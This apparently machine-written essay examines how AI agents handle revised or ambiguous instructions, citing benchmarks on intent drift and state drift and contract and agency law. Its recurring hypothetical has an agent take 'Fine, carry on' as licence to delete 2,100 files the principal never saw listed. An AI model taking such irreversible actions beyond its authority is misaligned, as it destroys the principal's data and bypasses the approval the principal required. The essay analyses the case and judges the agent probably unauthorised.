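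intent-drift gap = share fully correct (clean) − share fully correct (drift)

All eight models did much worse in the drift condition. They solved 57.6 to 64.0% of the tasks in the clean condition but only 18.4 to 26.4% after the hardest conversations, a drop of 34.4 to 44.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.2% to 18.4%. The easiest conversations still lowered scores by 19.2 to 30.4 points. In a larger set of tasks, the hardest conversations averaged 37 turns, with about two replaced values and two or three withdrawn constraints, which isn't many changes for a two-week job.

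Long conversations can confuse models even if nothing changes, so the researchers also ran a control with the same number of turns. The user gave the final request at the start and then kept confirming that it hadn't changed. Qwen3.5-122B had a mean score of 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with drift. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, although on grade-school math problems the model did no better in the control than with drift. The control gave the model the whole request at once, while the drift conversations revealed it in pieces, so some of the remaining difference may come from having to assemble the request rather than from the user's changes to it.

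An agent that goes wrong after a revision may have noticed the revision but applied it to the wrong thing. When a user deleted a goal, models often correctly left it out of the final answer. But when a user replaced a value in tasks that involved calling software functions, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong place. In the file case, an agent told to "make it three years" might similarly start keeping three copies of each file.

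Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested a repair, StateForge, in which a second model updates a list of the user's current requirements after each message and removes anything the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions based on it. On conversations of medium difficulty, this raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the correct final requirements raised it to 0.549, well below the clean score of 0.778. But in a rerun, an ordinary recap with the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text scored 0.441, compared with 0.428 for StateForge. The benefit may come from restating the request in some form rather than from the list itself.

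Newer models also have trouble with revisions. In *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, carried out 181 tasks on websites while a user added or replaced requirements. Some replacements depended on what the agent found, such as "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable." The models fully completed 28.2 to 43.1% of the tasks, and their next few actions fitted the revision 66.8 to 69.4% of the time. Delivering the requirements partway through had mixed effects on performance, so much of the failure probably comes from how hard the tasks were. The figure for the next few actions is more useful here because it shows that an agent that received a revision may not have followed it. That's a good reason to give those actions their own line on the timeline.

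New circumstances are easier to miss because they may arrive somewhere the agent isn't looking. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes a purchasing task in which a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request. A later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to treat such messages as irrelevant and keep to their original plan. The timeline therefore needs to show both when news arrived and when the agent first opened it, which could be days apart.

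Agents can also keep an instruction for a long time without a reminder. In an example from *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a user asked for weekday-only alarms, discussed four other subjects, and then requested two more alarms, giving only the times. The agent set both for weekdays. This is one example chosen by the agent's developers, so it shows only that an agent can retain an instruction this way.

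### Changes that the principal doesn't announce

If the principal changes their mind silently, the agent can find out only by asking or by noticing a clue. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao et al., 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that tests how well agents do this. The simulated users begin with a faulty request, which might omit a requirement or rest on a false assumption. Partway through, they may also decide, without saying so, to add, drop or replace a requirement, or to abandon the task for a different one.

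The users also have limited patience. In the standard setup they start with 10 patience points, and lose 2 for each question and 4 for each proposal they reject. An agent that asks about everything will soon have to act on the information it has.

The researchers compared ways of asking in an online shop and in two customer-service settings, where agents change orders or flight bookings. The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of these ways of asking, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

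| Way of asking | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Ask freely when something seems unclear | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Track the uncertain parts of the request and ask about the most important | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| Ask what would best separate the remaining options | 53.2 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
| Ask the question expected to be most informative | 56.0 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
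| Keep a record of what the user wants and check it before acting | 56.9 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| Do the same, and learn from earlier tasks how to ask | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

Asking helped only slightly in the shop, where one method did worse than never asking. It helped much more in retail service, where a mistake alters someone's order. Free-form questions added 17.7 points there, and the best method added only 4.0 more. When the user's wishes had changed and that changed the right answer, the average retail score was 33.3 without questions, 56.1 with free-form questions, and 61.9 for an agent that kept a record and checked it. The airline results varied too much between runs to rank the methods. An agent that deletes files is more like the customer-service agents, so one question before the second batch would probably have been worth the interruption.

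Agents that failed after a silent change were rarely just completing the old request. In the shop, only 4.4 to 9.7% of these failures would have counted as successes under the user's previous wishes. This measure doesn't count agents that followed the old request badly, but it's still a reason not to assume that an agent's wrong action would have been right before the change.

In the simulation, a question from the agent could lead the user to reconsider. This was a built-in assumption, but a plausible one. Seeing the list of 300 files could have reassured or alarmed the principal, so the timeline should include what the agent showed or asked as well as what the principal replied.

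The simulated users changed their minds at rates the researchers had set, so the benchmark can't show how often real people do. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 real sessions from a commercial agent platform they don't name. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges agreed, what the user asked for didn't fully match what they wanted. This figure covers badly expressed requests as well as changes of mind, and the company hasn't released the data.

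### Changes in how the agent treats the instruction

An agent can't follow an instruction it has lost through compaction, but it can also go wrong when the instruction is still in its context. Fan and colleagues call the second problem state drift, which they define as acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact, constraint or dependency although the current information is available.

The researchers looked for state drift in a test where the model always had every message it needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judge models from two different families both attributed 16 of the failures to state drift. In one of these, a user had mentioned a 5-gallon fish tank, a 20-gallon tank that came up many times, and a 1-gallon tank, set up for a friend's child, that came up once. When the user asked how many tanks they had, "including the one I set up for my friend's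 kid", the model answered two. It gave the right answer, three, when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

In the file case, the request for a list also came up once, near the beginning, and an agent could overlook it in the same way. Fan and colleagues' benchmark gives some reason to doubt that it would, because most systems did well on questions where an earlier statement still held and discarding it would have been a mistake. But answering a question about a rule is easier than remembering to apply it before deleting something.

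The diagnosis is also unreliable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Two passes by the same judge model reached 0.67 on whether a failure was state drift, but judges from different model families reached only 0.37. On why the agent had relied on the wrong information, agreement between passes of the same model was close to 0. Two people labeled 12 cases, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed, and found state drift in 8.3% and 25.0%, while the judge had found it in 50.0%. So if the condition was in the agent's context on day 15, a second AI reading the log probably couldn't tell whether the agent had overlooked it, misread it, or decided that "carry on" mattered more.

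An agent's earlier actions can also pull it away from its instructions. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, while messages in the simulation urged them to prioritize the environment instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal over 30 rounds, but the newer models they tested kept to it almost perfectly. They then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's history to continue for 10 more rounds, with the original goal still in the system message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognized the goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept pursuing the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test where the goal switched partway through.

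Unclear instructions caused some of this. GPT-5-mini, for example, did worse when the system message didn't specify that its budget included stocks it already held. The effect was weaker in a second setting, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, if another model handled part of a task, the timeline should have a line for the handover and one for the first action that departed from the instruction, even if nobody minded at the time. In the file case, the log rules out an earlier batch of unlisted deletions, because the 300 approved files and the 2,100 from day 15 account for all 2,400.

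### The file case as a timeline

Suppose the search turns up no messages or deletions beyond those already described. The timeline is then short.

| When | Event | What the principal thinks it required | What the agent thinks it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The order to delete old duplicates | Delete them | Delete them |
| Day 1 | "Show me the list before you delete anything" | Show a list and wait | Show a list and wait |
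| Day 6 | The agent shows 300 files | Wait for an answer | Wait for an answer |
| Day 6 | "Fine, carry on" | Delete these 300, then show the next list | Delete all the old duplicates |
| Days 6 to 15 | Any compaction | No change | No change |
| Day 15 | The agent deletes 2,100 files | No change, so this broke the condition | No change, so this was allowed |
| Day 15 | The principal complains | Show every list | Show every list from now on |

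The two readings first require different actions after "Fine, carry on". The sides may have understood "the list" differently since day 1, but the difference had no practical effect until then. The principal wrote nothing between day 6 and day 15 that resolves it, so the dispute depends on what happened on day 6.

A compaction that left out the condition could still explain why the agent deleted the files. But it wouldn't change what the principal had permitted, so people would still have to decide what "carry on" allowed. If the principal changed their mind after day 6 without saying so, that could explain the complaint, but it wouldn't change the earlier message.

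Other evidence could put the turning point on a different day. If the agent had written on day 10, "I'll delete the remaining duplicates without further lists," and the principal had replied "Great", the argument would mostly be about day 10.

Fan and colleagues tested a method that has rules for deciding which version of a fact is current, but the rules don't settle this case. Under one, later statements replace earlier ones, which favors the agent if "carry on" was about the need for lists. Under another, a fact stays in force until someone explicitly replaces it or it expires, which favors the principal because "carry on" doesn't mention lists. Choosing between them depends on what the principal's words meant.

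## Decide what the recorded words meant

By day 6 the principal and the agent were working from the same words but reading them differently. Contract law can help here because people often sign the same sentence and mean different things by it, and courts have been choosing between such readings for centuries. It can't settle the whole dispute, because the principal can change an instruction, unlike a contract, without the other side's consent. But most of its rules for choosing a meaning would work for a chat message too.

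### Whose meaning prevails

Many American courts follow the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, usually cited as the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Section 201, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints, has three rules:

1. If both sides attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs.
2. If they attached different meanings, one side's meaning governs if that side neither knew nor had reason to know of the other's, and the other side did know, or had reason to know, of theirs. What counts is the position when they made the agreement.
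3. Otherwise, neither side is bound by the other's meaning, and there may be no agreement at all.

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) recounts the usual illustration of the last rule, the 1864 English case Raffles v Wichelhaus. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed, one in October and one in December. By the time the cotton arrived on the later ship, the price had fallen, and the buyer refused it. The court found for the buyer, who argued that the two sides had never had the same sale in mind.

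Solan and colleagues point out that a finding of no agreement always helps the side that would have owed something. In the file case, deciding that neither meaning governed would leave the principal without 2,100 files.

Courts still try hard to work out what the words meant. In Frigaliment v B.N.S., a New York case from 1960, a Swiss buyer had ordered frozen "chicken" and received stewing fowl, which are older, tougher birds. The buyer said that "chicken" meant young birds fit for broiling. Judge Friendly looked at the cables between the two sides, the custom of the poultry trade, government regulations and the price. The price counted against the buyer, because the seller had agreed to 33 cents a pound when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and would have lost money on the buyer's reading. Friendly ruled for the seller because the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't.

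Joyner v. Adams, a 1987 case from North Carolina, is closer to the file case because the dispute was over how much of a job someone had to finish. A developer had to pay extra rent unless he had developed all the land by a certain date. The owner thought this meant putting up buildings, or at least being ready to start. The developer thought it meant dividing the land into lots and laying the water and sewer lines. The trial judge found that each had sincerely meant something different, but awarded the owner $93,695.75 on the principle that an unclear term counts against whoever drafted it. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge should have asked whether each side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The rule against the drafter settles who loses when wording is unclear without establishing what anyone meant, and the court thought it unsuitable for two experienced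 parties who had negotiated the clause together.

Even if the principal and the agent are both sincere, someone has to find out what each could have known on day 6 about how the other understood the words. This doesn't require deciding whether an AI agent can "know" anything, because people can check what information it had received. If the agent lost the request for a list in a compaction before day 6, that wouldn't necessarily excuse it, since a person who mislaid a letter would normally still have reason to know what was in it.

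### Rules that favor the record

If words have only one reasonable meaning, courts usually enforce it, and one side can't make the words ambiguous just by disagreeing about what they mean. Courts start from ordinary usage. In an example from the Restatement, a fire insurance policy on lumber in "sheds" doesn't cover lumber in the basement of a two-story warehouse, unless something suggests that the parties used the word differently.

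This plain meaning rule settles one part of the file case. Nobody could reasonably read "Show me the list before you delete anything" as permission to delete first and show a list afterwards. It doesn't settle the rest, because "carry on" means "continue", and the disagreement is about what the agent was supposed to continue.

The parol evidence rule applies when two parties adopt a document as the final statement of their terms. Neither can then use an earlier conversation to contradict the document, although they can often use one to explain an unclear term. Courts differ over how much of this evidence to hear before deciding whether a term is unclear. The rule doesn't cover changes made after signing.

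A chat with an agent usually has no such document. If the principal remembered a call on day 1 in which someone promised a list for every batch, the parol evidence rule wouldn't exclude evidence of that promise, because nobody had agreed that the chat was the final statement of the instructions. The promise might still be hard to prove, and courts have good reasons to distrust recollection. The rule would exclude it if the principal had approved a written task description that required a single list and stated that it contained all the instructions.

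Some contracts also have a clause barring oral changes. The UK Supreme Court upheld one in Rock Advertising v MWB (2018). Rock rented office space from MWB under a license stating that all changes had to be in writing and signed by both sides. When Rock fell behind on its payments, its director proposed a new schedule by phone and believed that MWB's credit controller had accepted it. MWB later locked Rock out. The trial judge found that the two had made an oral agreement, but the Supreme Court held that the clause made it ineffective.

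Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, thought people have good reasons to want these clauses, such as avoiding arguments about what someone said on the phone. He allowed an exception for someone who had relied on an informal change. That person would need words or conduct clearly indicating that the change was valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself.

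A principal could borrow this idea by writing on day 1, "This condition stays in force until I write 'no more lists'." "Fine, carry on" would then not end the condition. The principal in the file case wrote no such rule, so a clear enough informal message could have changed the instruction.

### When the record gives way

What people do under an agreement can be better evidence of its meaning than its wording. The Restatement gives "great weight" to a course of performance, meaning repeated conduct under the agreement that the other side knew about, could have objected to, and accepted. In one of its examples, a company agreed to pay royalties on a secret formula. It kept paying for 25 years after the formula became public, then argued that its duty had ended with the secrecy. Those 25 years of payments count strongly against that argument.

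The agent in the file case can't use this rule, because it showed one list and received one reply. According to the Restatement's comments, a single occasion isn't a course of performance, and neither is conduct by one side alone. The deletions on day 15 don't help, because if they did, an agent could prove it had permission by acting as though it did. If the agent had sent lists for five batches before skipping one, the earlier lists would support the principal. If it had deleted five batches without lists, reported each of them, and received "Thanks" every time, that pattern would support the agent.

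Waiver is different because it means giving up a right, not explaining what the right was. Someone who accepts late rent may have waived the right to object to that payment without agreeing that rent can always be late. In American sales law, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a failed attempt to change a contract count as a waiver. The person who made the waiver can withdraw it for the future with reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so much that withdrawal would be unfair. On day 6 the principal received the list they had asked for, so they hadn't yet gone without one. "Carry on" could be a waiver only if it gave up the right to later lists, and courts are usually reluctant to find that someone gave up a right without clear words or conduct.

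Reformation corrects a document that fails to state what both sides had agreed. Under section 155 of the Restatement, a court may rewrite the document if both sides were mistaken about its contents or effect. The person asking the court to do so has to prove the mistake by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" usually required in civil cases. If two people agree on a price of $52,000 and their lawyer types $25,000, emails that repeat the real price could be enough, but one person's memory of having wanted a different price wouldn't be.

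The principal probably couldn't get the log "reformed" to read "Show me every list", because the log contains the messages in which the two sides made their arrangement, and there is no earlier agreement that it could have recorded incorrectly. A compaction summary that turned "Fine, carry on" into approval for the whole job is a much better candidate for reformation, because anyone can compare it with the log and correct it.

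### How far to look beyond the words

Judges and scholars disagree about how much evidence to consider beyond the text. Bayern describes a tension between doing justice in individual cases and having general rules. Contextualists favor inquiring broadly into what the parties intended, while textualists favor focusing on what the parties wrote, a narrower approach that is supposedly more predictable.

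New York is the leading textualist state. In W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri (1990), a contract for the sale of land allowed either side to cancel if a lawsuit over the property was still unresolved after a certain date. The buyer said both sides had meant the clause to protect only the buyer. New York's highest court refused to consider the evidence for this because the word "either" was clear.

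California's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage (1968). A contractor working on the company's turbine had promised to pay for any "injury to property" arising from the work, and the turbine's cover fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered to prove that both sides had meant only property belonging to other people. The trial judge refused to consider that evidence because he thought the words were plain. The Supreme Court held that he should have considered it before deciding whether they were.

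In 2009, Scott, a leading textualist, counted 38 textualist states and nine contextualist ones, with the rest unclear. But Cunningham (2018), in *Contract Interpretation 2.0*, found that scholars from the two camps had classified some of the same states in opposite ways, so the count may depend a lot on who does the counting. He recommends choosing the approach that better suits each task rather than favoring one in every case.

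In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott defend interpreting contracts between firms from the text alone. Their definition of firms includes corporations with at least five employees. They argue that a firm with many contracts cares mostly about the average result. If courts that read only the text are right on average, a firm will lose some cases it should have won and win some it should have lost, and it would rather not pay for long trials about context. Firms that want a court to consider context can say so in the contract.

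That argument is much weaker for a person with one shared drive. They don't have a hundred other disputes whose outcomes could make up for losing the wrong files. They also probably didn't choose the words "carry on" by thinking about how someone would later interpret them, as a firm's lawyer might.

Contextualists' more basic reply is that nobody reads words without context. Judges who exclude evidence of what the parties meant still rely on their own experience of how people talk. Some contextualists also reject the premise that contract law should aim only at efficiency.

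Economic analysis doesn't always favor text, either. In a model by Shavell (2006), the best method of interpretation always beats enforcing contracts literally, because people can leave out some terms and rely on a court to fill them in. Real courts may fall well short of that method. In the model, the best reading of a term in a given situation is the one that would most benefit the kind of people who write such a contract. People who write "Show me the list before you delete anything" presumably worry about losing files, and most of them would gain more from a second list than they would lose in the few minutes it takes.

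### Posner's formula

Posner (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation*, treats the choice of method as a question of total cost:

C = x + p(x)[y + z + e(x, y, z)]

Here x is the cost of negotiating and writing the contract, and p(x) is the probability of a lawsuit, which depends partly on how carefully the parties wrote it. Their cost of litigating is y, the court's cost is z, and the cost of the court's mistakes is e. Spending more at any stage can make mistakes less likely.

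Take an invented example in which writing a contract costs $500 and there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit. If the court reads only the text, the lawsuit costs everyone $1,000 in total, but the court gets the meaning wrong 30% of the time. If the court also considers context, the lawsuit costs $6,000 and the court is wrong 10% of the time. A mistake costs the full amount at stake.

| Method | Total cost with $10,000 at stake | Total cost with $100,000 at stake |
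|---|---|---|
| Text only | $900 | $3,600 |
| Text and context | $1,200 | $2,100 |

For example, the $900 is 500 + 0.10 × (1,000 + 0.30 × 10,000). Reading only the text is cheaper for the small contract, while considering context is cheaper for the large one. The two methods cost the same when $25,000 is at stake.

The two camps mostly disagree about the numbers. Textualists think context doesn't improve accuracy much, because people remember or invent whatever helps them, and if it doesn't improve accuracy at all, gathering it is wasted effort however high the stakes. They also expect people to write more carefully when they know that only the text will count, which would raise x and lower p.

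Considering context costs less when there is an agent's log, because the log already contains so much of it. Reading the messages around "carry on" might take an hour. If considering context cost only $1,500 in the example, it would be the cheaper method whenever more than $2,500 was at stake. This applies only to context in the log, such as what the agent wrote when it sent the list. Evidence of what the principal privately thought is still expensive to get and hard to trust.

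### Why a disputed reading can seem obvious

Each side may think its reading is the only natural one. Psychologists use the term "false consensus bias" for overestimating how many others share one's view. Solan and colleagues tested for it using insurance terms that had divided the courts. They gave each of 120 people waiting at a park concession stand one of two short stories. In one, workers fell ill from inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, an explosion at a building site shook a nearby house, and the question was whether this was "earth movement". Each person answered and guessed how many out of 100 people would agree. The researchers then put the same questions to 64 judges, who guessed how many other judges would agree.

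| Group and term | Answer | Share who gave it | Average guess of how many would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Public, "pollution" | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Public, "earth movement" | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Public, "earth movement" | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, "pollution" | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges, "pollution" | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
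| Judges, "earth movement" | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The rest couldn't decide. Only four judges thought the sand was pollution, but on average they expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree. Judges guessed around 70% whichever answer they gave, so the majority who said the explosion wasn't earth movement were right about their colleagues, perhaps by luck. Most people in both groups were at least moderately confident.

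Self-interest doesn't seem to explain this. For half of the public, a "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant the opposite, but the answers barely differed. Solan and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment in which telling people about the bias didn't reduce it.

The researchers chose the stories because courts had disagreed about them, so the results don't show that people misjudge agreement about ordinary sentences. But "carry on" is a hard case of the same kind. Its meaning is clear when someone has paused halfway through a task, but less clear after a request for approval that covers one-eighth of the files.

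*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts settle disputed meanings with large surveys and adopt whichever meaning a majority supports. That would be excessive for a shared drive, but the principal could show the messages to five colleagues and ask, "What may the agent delete now?", without mentioning the complaint or which answer the principal prefers. Their answers would give some idea of how a reasonable reader would have taken the messages, though colleagues can't tell what the principal privately meant. The reasonable reading is what matters for deciding whether the agent had reason to know the principal's meaning.

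### Using a language model as the interpreter

People could also ask a language model what the recorded words meant. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) follow up their earlier proposal, called generative interpretation, that courts use models to help interpret contracts. Critics had objected that nobody could check a model's reading, because there is no answer key for what a contract means. Others had found that models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

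Arbel and Hoffman hid clauses that people had written into contracts and used them as the answer key. In a contract between a musician and a booking agency, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert didn't happen, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Readers saw the rest of the contract, learned that the musician had canceled after a fall, and chose one of four answers about whether the agency should get its commission. Across three contracts like this, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time, and six language models were right 88% of the time on average.

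Much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When they saw only the contract's title and the questions, they were still right 68% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. In a further test with 119 recent contracts, the models scored 87% overall. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 59.8% when it departed from it. (A model did this classification, so the split is approximate.)

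A model might therefore be good at predicting what people usually mean by "carry on" but worse at noticing that this principal wanted something unusual. Asking several models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, all six models missed the same five contracts. The wording of the question can also change the answer. In another test, researchers asked models whether one side should win and, in a separate session, whether the other side should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time, so in roughly one case in seven the result depended on which side the question asked about.

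Arbel and Hoffman recommend treating a model's answer as evidence that the other side can challenge, not as a verdict. Whoever relies on an answer should disclose the model, its version, the exact prompt and the settings, so that the other side can run its own test. They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract, before either side knows which one would favor it. In the file case, the agent that deleted the files is a poor interpreter because its context may already contain a summary based on its own reading. A fresh model should interpret the original messages instead.

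The experiments also tested only hidden clauses that people had agreed on and put into words, a limit that matters more as agents do more of the writing. If two people never thought about an issue, or disagreed and left it out, there may be no shared intention to recover. And when AI agents draft a contract, it may contain clauses that no human considered. A model could predict such a clause perfectly without revealing anything about what a person wanted. Arbel and Hoffman point out that agency law can attribute the act of signing to a principal, but doesn't explain what a clause means to a principal who never read it. They suggest that courts may have to look at the instructions the principal gave the agent, with the prompt serving as "the new parol evidence", though they don't claim to have solved the problem.

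Suppose an agent writes a 40-step plan for a task, and step 31 reads, "Treat approval of the first batch as approval of later batches." If the principal never opened the plan, step 31 is good evidence of how the agent interpreted its instructions. It is very poor evidence of what the principal wanted, which is better judged from the principal's own messages.

### The best case for the principal

The principal should begin with the word "anything". They asked to see the list before the agent deleted anything, and 2,100 of the deleted files were never on a list they saw. A single list would satisfy the instruction only if it named everything the agent was going to delete, so the agent can't justify showing a partial list by pointing out that "the list" is singular. If the job needed several lists, a reader can treat "the list" as plural, because the Restatement's comments allow this when the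 context calls for it.

In one of the Restatement's examples, someone asks a supplier to provide their nephew, a shopkeeper, with china for a year, and guarantees payment of the bills "to the amount of $200". The supplier sells the nephew $2,000 worth, and the nephew pays the first $1,000 and then defaults. The guarantee continues throughout the year, rather than ending with the first $200 of purchases, because its purpose was to support a series of sales. A request to check files before deletion also has a continuing purpose if the deletions come in batches.

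The Restatement also prefers readings that give every term some effect, and gives specific terms more weight than general ones. Its comments explain that people often use general language without thinking about everything it covers. "Show me the list before you delete anything" is specific, while "carry on" is very general. If "carry on" meant "continue in the same way", both messages would have an effect. On the agent's reading, the request for a list stopped applying after one-eighth of the deletions.

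Arbel and Hoffman describe a test that English courts use for terms people leave unstated. A court imagines a bystander suggesting the term during the negotiations, and adds it if both sides would have answered impatiently, "Oh, of course!" On day 1, a bystander might have asked, "If there's a second batch, do you want to see that list too?" The principal could easily have given that answer, and the agent had no obvious reason to object.

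### The best case for the agent

The agent can say that it did what the principal asked. It showed a list before deleting anything, and the principal looked at 300 names and wrote "Fine". The principal may have wanted to check whether the agent could recognize a duplicate, and 300 files are plenty for that. Few people want to read 2,400 file names, which is often why they give the job to an agent.

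"Carry on" also fits the whole job better than a single batch. The principal had given the agent one task, clearing the drive of old duplicates, and people normally say "carry on" about a task already under way. Someone approving only the 300 files would more naturally have written "OK, delete these". A later message can also replace an earlier one. The Restatement's preference for giving every term an effect yields when people show that they have changed their arrangement.

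The agent's last argument is that the principal wrote both sentences and could have made either clearer. This relies on the rule from Joyner v. Adams that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter. The argument has some force, because the agent had no part in choosing the words. But courts apply that rule mostly to protect people who had no real chance to question the wording, and the agent could have asked what "carry on" covered.

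### What the agent wrote with the list

"Fine, carry on" was a reply, so its meaning depends largely on the message it answered. The file case includes a list of 300 files but no covering message. Four possible versions of the missing message would lead to different results.

| What the agent wrote with the list | What "Fine, carry on" most naturally allowed |
|---|---|
| "These are all the old duplicates I found." | Deleting those 300, because the principal had no reason to expect more |
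| "This is the first batch." | Deleting those 300, then showing the next batch |
| "This is a sample. If it looks right, I'll delete the rest." | Deleting all the old duplicates |
| Nothing | Either reading is possible, but the request from day 1 favors the principal's |

With the sample message, the principal would have had reason to know how the agent would take the reply, and their private wish to see every file would carry little weight. Without any covering message, the agent had reason to know that the principal might expect another list, because it had been asked to show the list before deleting anything. The principal had no sign that the agent would treat one list as enough. Under section 201, the principal's meaning would then prevail, provided they meant only the 300 files when they wrote "carry on". If they meant the whole job and later forgot, both sides attached the same meaning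 to the words on day 6, and that meaning governs regardless of what the principal remembers now.

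## Decide whether the agent had authority and whose wishes govern now

Under contract law, the principal has the better claim about "carry on", at least if the agent sent the list of 300 files without a covering message. But contract law is designed for bargains, and the principal and the agent never made one. The agent gave up nothing on day 1, had no interest of its own in how many lists it showed, and couldn't have refused a request for ten more. The law of agency is meant for relationships like this, in which one person acts for another and under their control. It gives separate answers about the 2,100 deletions and about what the agent should do next.

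### Why an instruction is different from a bargain

A principal and an agent are less equal than the two sides of a contract, who can each hold the other to it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency, an agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and act loyally for the principal's benefit. The principal can revoke the agent's authority even after agreeing not to, though breaking that agreement may cost the principal money. In *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, DeMott (2014) regards control as what makes agency distinctive, and instructions as central to control.

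People should read an agent's instructions differently from a contract. A contract's meaning depends mainly on what each side knew when they made it. An agent's authority depends on what the agent can reasonably understand when it acts, because the principal may have said or done something since giving the instructions. An agent also has to read its instructions with the principal's interests in mind, while a seller may prefer whichever reasonable reading suits the seller.

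### Section 2.02, clause by clause

Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints section 2.02 of the *Restatement*, which has three clauses on how far an agent's authority extends.

Under clause (1), the agent may take any action that the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and any action necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both are judged by what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. In the casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline for the trip but not a gaming system. Similarly, the agent in the file case could open files to compare them, but it couldn't defend skipping the second list as incidental, because removing duplicates doesn't require skipping it.

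A routine act can also include a larger one that the agent has no authority to take. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements. A magazine then sends a check with a line on the back under which any endorsement releases all claims. The manager knows that giving up claims isn't part of her job, so under clause (1) she has no authority to release them. The equivalent on a shared drive might be a deletion that also erased colleagues' comments on the files.

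Under clause (2), if the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs, even if the words could mean something else. If it doesn't know, the meaning is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand from the words in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty. In contract law, sometimes neither side's meaning governs, but here there is always a reading to fall back on. Because the words are read from the agent's position, a private intention that the agent had no way to detect doesn't count.

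Clause (3) requires the agent's view of the principal's objectives to fit what the principal has conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from how the job began. For example, a principal who started by complaining that the drive was full has different objectives from one who had just lost a client's draft to a careless cleanup.

By these tests, the agent probably lacked authority on day 15. It had been asked to show the list "before you delete anything", but it had shown only one-eighth of the files, and no reply had mentioned the rest. A reasonable person might have wondered whether "carry on" covered everything, but probably wouldn't have been confident enough to delete 2,100 files. If the agent had called the list a sample and offered to delete the rest, "carry on" would have given it authority.

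"Notice" is harder to apply when the agent is software because, as Kolt points out, it's unclear how to determine what an AI agent knows or should know. For instructions, the log can stand in for the agent's knowledge, as it did under contract law, and losing the request in a compaction doesn't excuse the agent here either.

Perhaps the agent guessed right, and the principal meant the whole job but has since forgotten. Contract law would then favor the agent, but the *Restatement* of agency requires the agent's belief to be reasonable as well as correct, so an agent that guessed right without good grounds arguably still lacked authority. The principal would have lost nothing they wanted to keep at the time, but would have good reason not to trust the agent's next guess.

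### Reading an instruction as the principal would want

An agent can follow an instruction word for word and still defeat its purpose. The agent in the file case could have posted a list of 2,100 names and deleted the files one second later. It would technically have shown the principal the names first, but the only sensible reason to show the list was to give the principal a chance to object.

DeMott uses the duty of loyalty as the standard for interpreting instructions. An agent can't use a gap or an arguable ambiguity to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents. It must interpret its instructions according to what it reasonably believes the principal wants at the time it acts. The principal may have left the instructions vague on purpose, perhaps because the agent is better trained or because nobody could list every possible situation in advance.

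Suppose the owner of a riding school tells the manager, "Buy no more horses," because money is short. The manager then signs a five-year lease on ten horses. The manager had no authority to sign, even though a lease isn't a purchase, because the manager knew why the owner gave the instruction. If a neighbor offered the school a free horse with a year's feed, the manager could more reasonably accept, since the horse would cost the owner nothing for now.

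A purchase is harder to judge when it violates the wording of the instructions but might serve their purpose. Say a horse dies the day before a paid event, and replacing it would cost less than refunding the customers. Kolt notes, citing DeMott, that agents can sometimes depart from explicit instructions. But a manager who could phone the owner has little excuse for guessing what the owner wants.

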